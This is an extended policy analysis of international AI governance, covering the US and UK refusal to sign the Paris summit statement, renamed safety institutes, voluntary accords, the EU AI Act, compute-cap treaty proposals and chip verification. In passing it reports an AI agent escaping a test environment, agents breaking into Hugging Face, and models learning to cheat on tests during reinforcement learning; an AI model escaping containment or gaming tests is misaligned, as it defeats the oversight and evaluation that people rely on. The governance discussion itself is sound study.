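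Britain's stated objection was that the text was too weak, which is nearly the opposite of Vance's. This criticism is fair, since the signatories said almost nothing about security. But one person close to the government called the wording "too restrictive", according to the Financial Times article *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The text may have been vague in some places and restrictive in others, or different officials may have disliked it for different reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC that it was hard to work out what the government disagreed with.

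Environmental language is an unlikely answer. Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit, along with one on cybersecurity.

### Whether Britain followed Washington

Many people suspected that Britain had simply copied the United States. The Times thought Downing Street appeared to have sided with Washington, and the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI saw both strategic alignment with the United States and an older British preference for lighter rules than the European Union's. The prime minister's office denied it, with a spokesman saying "This isn't about the US," according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025).

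Britain's denial that it followed the United States is weak evidence, because a government that had done so would also have denied it. Britain had a motive to follow. Trump was imposing tariffs on imported steel and aluminium that week, and the BBC reported that the British government did not plan to retaliate immediately while it tried to stay on good terms with his administration. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with the United States.

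Britain's later endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is better evidence of why it did not sign the Paris statement. The declaration was hardly better on security, so a government with a firm minimum standard for security would have refused both texts. The official explanation, that the Paris statement did not address security enough, may be partly true, but it cannot be the whole reason.

Britain and the United States made the same choice about signing at all four summits, but this is weak evidence that their decisions were linked. Nearly everyone invited to Bletchley Park and Seoul signed something, as did most of those who went to New Delhi. Only the joint refusal in Paris is informative, and a single match could be a coincidence.

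### The renamed British institute

Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle presented the new name as a renewed focus but promised that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

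The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to look for uses of AI in public services. It included a supportive quotation from Dario Amodei, who had criticised the Paris summit that week. Kyle evidently saw no conflict between testing a company's models for serious dangers and asking the company to help the British economy grow.

The British government was still worried about loss of control after the name change. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited Bengio's report and said that the government had to consider the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but "we cannot afford to ignore them". He repeated the passage in a formal statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

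The passage came from a government that had just refused to sign the Paris statement, yet it was more explicit about loss of control than anything in that statement. The institute acted on this concern in July 2025 by launching the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. By 2026 the institute was part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, according to its official page, *AI Security Institute*.

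The change of name therefore seems to have been mostly about bias and free speech, two subjects that irritated the new US administration. Kyle may have had that irritation in mind. He also wrote that the democratic world had to rally together to keep its lead in AI, a view Vance could also have expressed.

### The renamed American institute

The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised such standards would no longer limit innovators.

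The center, which Biden's officials had set up to find dangers in AI, would still test models under voluntary agreements with companies, but it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would compare American systems with those of "adversaries" and look for hidden back doors in foreign AI. It also gained the job of representing American interests abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of AI companies by other governments.

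Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn from reducing long-term risk to innovation, speed and global competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under another name. MacKenzie was probably right about weapons and hacking, but the word "demonstrable" supports Carvao on extinction. Testers can show that a model helps a novice with a pathogen, but nobody can demonstrate human extinction ahead of time, so officials who wait for a demonstration will never address that risk.

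The center's new director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain gives its own institute. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference, though others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

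It also has another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the name only follows Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence", which the federal government has now adopted. When Trump announced the term, he also backed industry self-regulation and promised to keep America's lead over China, according to *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (IANS, 2026).

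The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but still had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An unpublished test does not show Beijing that Washington is worried, though it may protect Americans just as well as a published one.

### Four possible explanations

Each government might have refused to sign because it did not believe in the extinction risk, because it believed in the risk but feared a rival more, because it objected to other parts of the text, or because it put its own industry first.

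| Explanation | Prediction for Paris | Prediction for New Delhi | Fit with the United States | Fit with Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not believe in the danger | Sign, as the text left it out | Sign | Explains the speech but not the refusal | Poor |
| Feared a rival more | Sign, unless unwilling to join China | The same | Fear of the rival is clear, belief in the danger is not | Little evidence |
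| Objected to other parts | Refuse | Sign if those parts were gone | Good | Possible, but nobody has named the parts |
| Put industry first | Refuse if the text might encourage foreign rules | Sign, as everything was voluntary | Good | Fair |

A minister who thinks that extinction by AI is a fantasy has no reason to object to a text that ignores it, so disbelief alone should have led the United States to sign. Disbelief is consistent with Vance's tone and the emphasis on "demonstrable risks", but the administration must have had some further reason for refusing. Disbelief is a poor explanation for Britain's refusal, because Kyle acknowledged in writing within two weeks that the models themselves could be dangerous.

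Fear of a rival would be the most damaging explanation for the books' theory, because it would mean that a government can accept the danger and race anyway. Vance's speech clearly shows the wish to stay ahead of rivals, but evidence that the administration accepts the danger is missing. An administration that privately feared losing control of AI would probably spend heavily on ways to keep control, yet its own testing center has very little money and a list of priorities that doesn't mention the subject. The intelligence agencies could be doing such work in secret. Even so, a government that feared both AI and its rivals could have signed a non-binding text without slowing down. Washington may not have wanted its name beside China's, but it accepted that in New Delhi.

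The wording explains the American choices better. The administration reportedly disliked the phrase "inclusive and sustainable". It refused to sign a declaration with those words in the title, then a year later endorsed one with neither word in its title. The New Delhi declaration did cover energy efficiency, but that can save money as well as reduce carbon emissions. Britain's official explanation for not signing was also the wording, but its response to the New Delhi declaration casts doubt on that.

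Vance devoted more of his speech to concern for industry than to anything else. The Paris statement could not have directly cost American companies money. But its signatories wanted AI to be safe and trustworthy "taking into account international frameworks for all", and the US administration, which was fighting European rules, might well have worried that the European Union would cite that phrase against it. The New Delhi declaration carried less of that risk because it repeatedly used the word "voluntary". In Britain, ministers had just published a plan to attract AI investment, and Kyle described even the security institute as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

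The most likely explanation for the US refusal is a dislike of both foreign rules and two particular words in the declaration. The same people probably held both objections. Britain's motives are less clear. A mixture of concern for growth, concern for security and reluctance to stand apart from Washington seems more plausible than any one of these alone.

The New Delhi summit does little to show which explanation is right, because all four are consistent with both governments signing there. A better test would be a text that acknowledged the possibility of losing control of AI, imposed no obligations and avoided all other contentious subjects. A government that did not believe in the danger would be reluctant to sign it, while one that was only worried about its rivals could sign. The Bletchley Declaration was fairly close to this, but Biden and Sunak were in office then, and no summit host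 has put such a text to Trump.

### Whether they refused to cooperate against extinction

Signing the Paris statement would not have committed China or the United States to anything about extinction, so the American refusal to sign did not break off any cooperation against it. Neither China's signature nor the American refusal shows whether either country would agree to hold back from superintelligence.

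The refusal is still weak evidence of the two governments' priorities. A government that seriously feared extinction would probably have accepted an adjective it disliked to keep the summits going. Britain could also have proposed the text on security that it said it wanted. A later British prime minister did call for an agreement on human control of AI in November 2026, but by then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

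Vance's speech probably mattered more than the missing signature. Even a state that plans to race benefits from sounding cautious, but Vance told a room that included Chinese delegates that America would not hold back. Beijing had some reason to believe him because he gave up that benefit by saying so. The speech doesn't prove what the administration planned, since he was also addressing investors, voters and European regulators and might have said the same things to them regardless. But a Chinese official who had hoped for American restraint would have left Paris less hopeful and with a better excuse for not restraining China.

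### How much Paris shows about the theory

A worked example with invented numbers can show how far the failure in Paris should shift someone's belief in the books' theory. "Failure" here means that the governments did not agree to restrain frontier AI development.

Suppose that under the books' theory, governments have an 80% chance of reaching such an agreement if they accept the danger and a 10% chance if they don't. Under a rival theory, the chance is 10% either way. Before the summit, an observer thinks the two theories are equally likely.

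Now suppose there was only a 20% chance that the governments in Paris accepted the danger. Under the books' theory, the probability that they accepted it and still failed is 20% × 20%, or 4%, and the probability that they did not accept it and failed is 80% × 90%, or 72%. The total probability of failure is 76%, compared with 90% under the rival theory. Because failure was likely under both theories, it is weak evidence against the books' theory, and the observer's belief in that theory drops from 50% to 76 ÷ (76 + 90), or 46%.

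If there was a 90% chance that the governments accepted the danger, failure has a probability of only 27% under the books' theory. The observer's belief in the theory then falls to 27 ÷ (27 + 90), or 23%. Failure is strong evidence against the theory here but weak evidence in the other case, and the two cases differ only in what the governments believed beforehand.

| Chance that the governments accepted the danger | Belief in the theory after failure | Belief if they had agreed |
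|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 52% |
| 20% | 46% | 71% |
| 50% | 38% | 82% |
| 90% | 23% | 88% |

The low rows look more realistic. An agreement to restrain AI would have needed both Washington and Beijing, and the chance that both accepted the danger is at most the chance that the more doubtful one did. After Vance's speech, few people would put the American figure at 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares's version requires governments to be nearly certain of extinction. Hardly any were in February 2025, so the Paris summit provides little evidence for or against it.

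Someone who trusts the theory can take each failure as a sign that governments did not really accept the danger. In the 20% case, they would cut their estimate of acceptance to about 5% after Paris. This reasoning is legitimate, but if it becomes a habit, no failure will ever count against the theory. Defenders can avoid this by saying in advance what would count as acceptance, and measuring it by something other than whether an agreement follows.

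Including the other summits strengthens the test only a little. If there was a 20% chance that governments accepted the danger, and their view did not change between summits, four failures in a row would lower belief in the theory only to 44%. More failures would have little further effect, because they would mostly confirm that the same governments were still unconvinced.

The example also overstates how well Paris tests the theory. It assumes that governments that feared extinction would have had an 80% chance of agreeing on restraint at that meeting, but France had not put any restraint on the agenda. Suppose the chance was 15%, because even ministers who feared extinction would be unlikely to adopt a limit that nobody had drafted. Then even with a 90% chance that governments accepted the danger, the failure would lower belief in the theory only from 50% to 49%.

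## Why no agreement limits the development of frontier AI

None of the summit texts contained a limit on frontier AI, so they could not have limited it even if every country had signed them. An agreement that limits frontier AI would have to identify who must obey it, set a ceiling that rival engineers would measure in the same way, let others check compliance, and set a consequence for cheating. New START had most of these features, since it set a ceiling on warheads and let each side's inspectors count them.

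As of December 2026, no agreement limits the development of frontier AI. Governments and companies have made many other promises about AI, some of them legally binding.

### What the companies promised

By the time of the Paris summit, 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments, up from the original 16. Each company was due to publish a safety framework before the summit, and in March 2025 the evaluator METR counted 12 that had published one. The French company Mistral was not among them.

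The vaguer promises are harder to assess, because nobody has the authority to decide whether companies kept them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the safety details. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and the matter ended there. Earlier, at Bletchley Park, four developers had agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

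Competition has weakened the most demanding promise, which was to hold back any model whose risk exceeded the company's own threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without them. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody while its rivals carried on. The Seoul text allows such changes if the company explains them publicly. Still, a company will sometimes hold back without a law, at least after an alarming incident. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment.

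On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and report all of it to independent board members. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord sets no level of capability at which a company must stop development, so an auditor could find that a model is extremely dangerous and that the company's controls are working as the accord recommends.

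### European law

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest law in force. It puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

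The 10²⁵ figure triggers duties, but a company may exceed it a thousandfold if it does the paperwork and manages the risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which is the closest thing anywhere to a legal limit on frontier AI. However, the law exempts military uses, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. It would probably not apply to a company that trained a dangerous model in Texas and never offered it to Europeans.

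The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it, but China has not. The treaty binds only those that ratify it, and requires them to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves out national defence and most research, and lets each party choose how to apply its principles to private companies.

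### The United Nations, Washington and Beijing

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research but does not recommend policies, and it is not allowed to cover military AI. Neither body can impose binding rules. Even so, the following month Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

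The two leading AI powers have preferred to deal with each other directly. The next step after Biden and Xi's understanding about nuclear weapons was a channel for handling AI incidents, which Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both sides mentioned the channel in their statements, although the summit brought no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline. It could keep one country from mistaking a runaway program for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require either to build less powerful AI.

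Accounts of the meeting in Shenzhen that November differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish minimum guardrails, whereas EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on advanced technology. Both could be right if the leaders only stated an intention to establish guardrails. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how humans would stay involved in military decisions that use AI.

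| Instrument | Who must comply | Main duty | Penalty | Caps capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies, by choice | Publish a safety framework and keep to it | None | Only if a company caps itself |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Companies that offer AI in the EU | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Fines, or removal from the market | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Countries that ratify it | Protect human rights and democracy | No fines | No |
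| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Nobody | Summarise research and talk | None | No |
| US–China understandings, 2024–2026 | The two governments, politically | Keep humans in military decisions, report incidents, talk | None | No |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies, by choice | Monitor and audit models | None | No |

### Deciding what to limit

Ideally a treaty would ban dangerous capabilities, but developers don't know exactly what a model can do until they have built it. Computing power is easier to limit because a developer can estimate it before training starts. One early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), combined such a limit with principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

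The most detailed proposal so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ceiling is deliberately low. It would have ruled out the training of DeepSeek's R1, a model anyone can already download, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

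A ceiling on computing power becomes less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to achieve the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and governments cautiously set the ceiling ten times lower, at 10²⁵, the capability will take 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. A few weeks later, a developer could reach that capability legally. In general, the ceiling lasts for the logarithm of the safety margin divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain, which here is log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years.

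| Efficiency gain each year | A ceiling 10 times below the danger lasts | A ceiling 100 times below lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |

The threefold figure is an average over years when people did nearly all the research, and the rate might well be higher now that AI helps. Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 7.2. Another invention that saved as much would use up 1.8 of the 2.1 years at once.

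If governments lowered the ceiling every year to keep pace with a threefold annual gain, a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would fall to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ after ten years. A good gaming computer could do that many operations within a week, so police would have to watch people's homes. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research on better AI methods as well, though they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. They would exempt work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

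Recent figures from Anthropic suggest how quickly a compute threshold written into law can go out of date. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Biden's 2023 order required reports only on models above 10²⁶, so if Trump had kept it, it might have missed many of the models that officials most needed to know about. The EU's lower threshold has held up better, and the Commission can also add models that fall below it.

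### Checking chips and data centres

AI chips are easier to inspect than germs or lines of code because they are expensive, few factories can make the best ones, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to find the existing chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Governments would then track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

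An H100 in a well-run data centre can do roughly 10¹⁵ training operations a second. Sixteen would take about two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, so a small unmonitored group could hardly break the ban quickly. But they would reach 10²², where the draft starts to require approval, in about a week, so inspectors would have to rely on informers to find unapproved runs of that size. A state with 100,000 hidden H100s could pass 10²⁴ in under three hours and 10²⁶ in about 12 days. The scheme therefore depends on finding nearly all the large stocks of chips before it starts.

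Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are being used for, without seeing the owner's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chip, which could keep a record of its work that the owner can't alter. Two use separate devices attached to the chips. The other three depend on people, for example through interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

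One of the attached devices is a network tap, which copies some of the data passing between chips. Inspectors could use the copy to re-run a small piece of the chips' work on a computer that both sides trust. If the owner claimed to be answering customers' questions but was training a new model, the results would not match. Other sensors could measure a building's electricity use to check whether the owner had declared all the work done there.

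Several imperfect checks can be reliable in combination. If each of the six layers missed a violation 30% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it less than 0.1% of the time. In practice the failures would be related, because a government that controls the building, the staff and the courts could defeat several layers together. Baker and colleagues also caution that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need constant physical access to the chips until then. The United States and China would each have to let the other's inspectors into the buildings where their companies keep their most valuable secrets.

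Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview them and track where they work. That plan was reasonable in 2025, but it becomes less useful as AI takes over more of the research, because an inspector can't tell from a list of employees what a company's models are working on.

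Verification doesn't have to be perfect. By the logic of the game theory examples, a frightened government could accept an agreement whose inspections catch most cheating, but one that is only mildly worried would refuse however good the inspections were. Better technology for checking chips could therefore make an agreement possible somewhat sooner, but governments would still have to be frightened enough to accept it.

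### Withdrawal and countries that stay out

Inspectors can expose secret violations, but they can't stop a country from openly breaking an agreement. Arms control treaties usually let a member leave after giving notice, which is three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This notice gives the other members time to respond if the country needs years to build a weapon, but very little if it already has 100,000 chips and can train a forbidden model in 12 days.

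Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If governments destroyed the existing chips and closed the factories, a country that left the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild what it required. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. This makes the agreement much easier to accept, but it also means that a country that left could resume development much sooner.

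Countries that never join an agreement are a separate problem. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. For countries that refuse to join, Scher and colleagues propose starting with export controls on chips and chip-making machines, then using diplomacy and sanctions, and finally disrupting the country's AI project by other means. That last step is close to the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on.

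Control of the chip supply would give members of an agreement power over outsiders, much as trade restrictions did under the Montreal Protocol. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. But Washington already uses this power against Beijing, so China has a strong reason to build its own supply. The more China succeeds, the weaker the threat of cutting off chips will be under any future agreement, including one that China wants to help enforce.

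Even a working agreement could collapse from suspicion. Scher and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that leaders who believed someone was secretly building superintelligence might scrap the deal and build it first.

None of these obstacles explains why governments haven't started to negotiate. In 1963, negotiators couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, so they banned the other kinds. Governments could likewise begin with the largest data centres, which are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues blame a lack of political will. They wrote that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They add that leaders who understood the danger would find the will, which is also the books' theory.

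### The calls for a limit

People outside government have been more willing to call for limits. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI behaviors and uses, and to enforce the bans. Its examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting it copy itself without human approval. The deadline is less than four weeks away. Trump and Xi's understanding about military decisions overlaps with one of the proposed bans, but it includes no way to check compliance or enforce it.

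The Statement on Superintelligence, which Russell signed, followed that October and went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public backs it. Tens of thousands of people had signed it by the end of the year. The statement doesn't define how much agreement is enough or appoint anyone to judge. Experts disagree so widely about loss of control that the ban could last for decades, which many signatories would accept.

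A year later, on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on the superintelligence they are trying to build. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its own future. The limits would apply to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin explains that they would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The post doesn't name a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty.

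The week before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. More capable models tend to have lower scores. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought limiting perplexity was much better than limiting computing power alone, because so much progress comes from using that power efficiently. A perplexity limit would still apply to a developer who found a way to reach the forbidden score with less computing power.

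A limit on perplexity would have a different loophole, because developers measure perplexity after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures. He objected, however, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. During this stage, models learn to act as agents and some have learned to cheat on their tests, so the limit could encourage the training that most worries safety researchers.

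Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best such models did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Progress would be far from stopped, but safety researchers would have roughly twice as long to work on each generation of models.

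The figures Anthropic published with Kaplan's article also cover three models it had built since August but not released. The newest is well ahead of Anthropic's best public model, according to 凤凰网. An inspector who checked only products on sale would have missed all three.

Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the AI industry has to slow down, though he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes that American law require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and some control over the overall pace of development. He also wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The speed limit would be closer to a binding limit than anything in force, but it would apply only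 to companies under American law.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One objection concerns who is making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and questions whether the industry should police itself. A leading company would gain from a rule that kept every company in its current position, which is a good reason to have someone else write the rule but a poor reason to go without one.

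Of the leaders of large countries, Andy Burnham has come closest to asking for an agreement on control. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to settle while it leads the G20 in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself in ways that nobody can guarantee to control, but none of the guardrails forbids companies from building such a system. If governments took the first guardrail literally, they might have to forbid it, because developers can't promise to step in once they no longer understand what the system is doing.

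### Whether a limit would do harm

The simplest objection to a limit is that it would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei entered the field because he expected it to speed up cures for major diseases, and during a long pause patients could die whom those cures would have saved. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up valuable technology and America's lead. It would allow existing models and specialised medical tools to stay in use, but nobody knows how many discoveries need the more general systems it would ban.

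Amodei also worries that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. This is a strong argument against a pause by democracies alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that also binds China. The main dispute about such an agreement is whether inspectors could catch cheating.

A limit could also help authoritarians at home, because governments that track chips, approve training runs and keep lists of researchers might use the same powers against critics. Scher and colleagues reply that continuing without a limit is worse, since between one and ten people might end up in command of a superintelligence. The strength of that reply depends on how near superintelligence is. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly and remain under control, a treaty would create these surveillance powers without preventing any harm.

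Some critics would wait until the danger is clearer, and they can point to the 10²⁶ threshold as an early rule that aged badly. Scher and colleagues think waiting could make a limit much harder to enforce. Until someone trains a dangerous model, inspectors need to look only for large training runs. After that, a thief could copy the model, and inspectors would have to watch every group of chips big enough to run it. Scher and colleagues also don't want to rely on better defences, because attackers might have a new capability for months or years before defenders catch up.

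A long pause might also make its end more dangerous. If factories kept making chips while the agreement banned large training runs, someone could start using a huge stockpile as soon as the ban ended, and AI would advance suddenly rather than gradually. Governments could reduce this risk by raising the limit on training runs in stages, provided that the agreement ended as planned and did not collapse.

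There is also a case for a short pause instead of a long one. Several companies hope that AI will soon do the research needed to keep AI under control, which would make decades of delay wasteful. Scher and colleagues think this might work if developers were far more careful than they are now. But the first systems able to do the research might not be trustworthy, and the people checking their answers would be relying on the methods that the research is meant to replace. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Britain's AI Security Institute was more cautious on the day that Burnham proposed his compact, finding "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,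 calls for global action* (2026).
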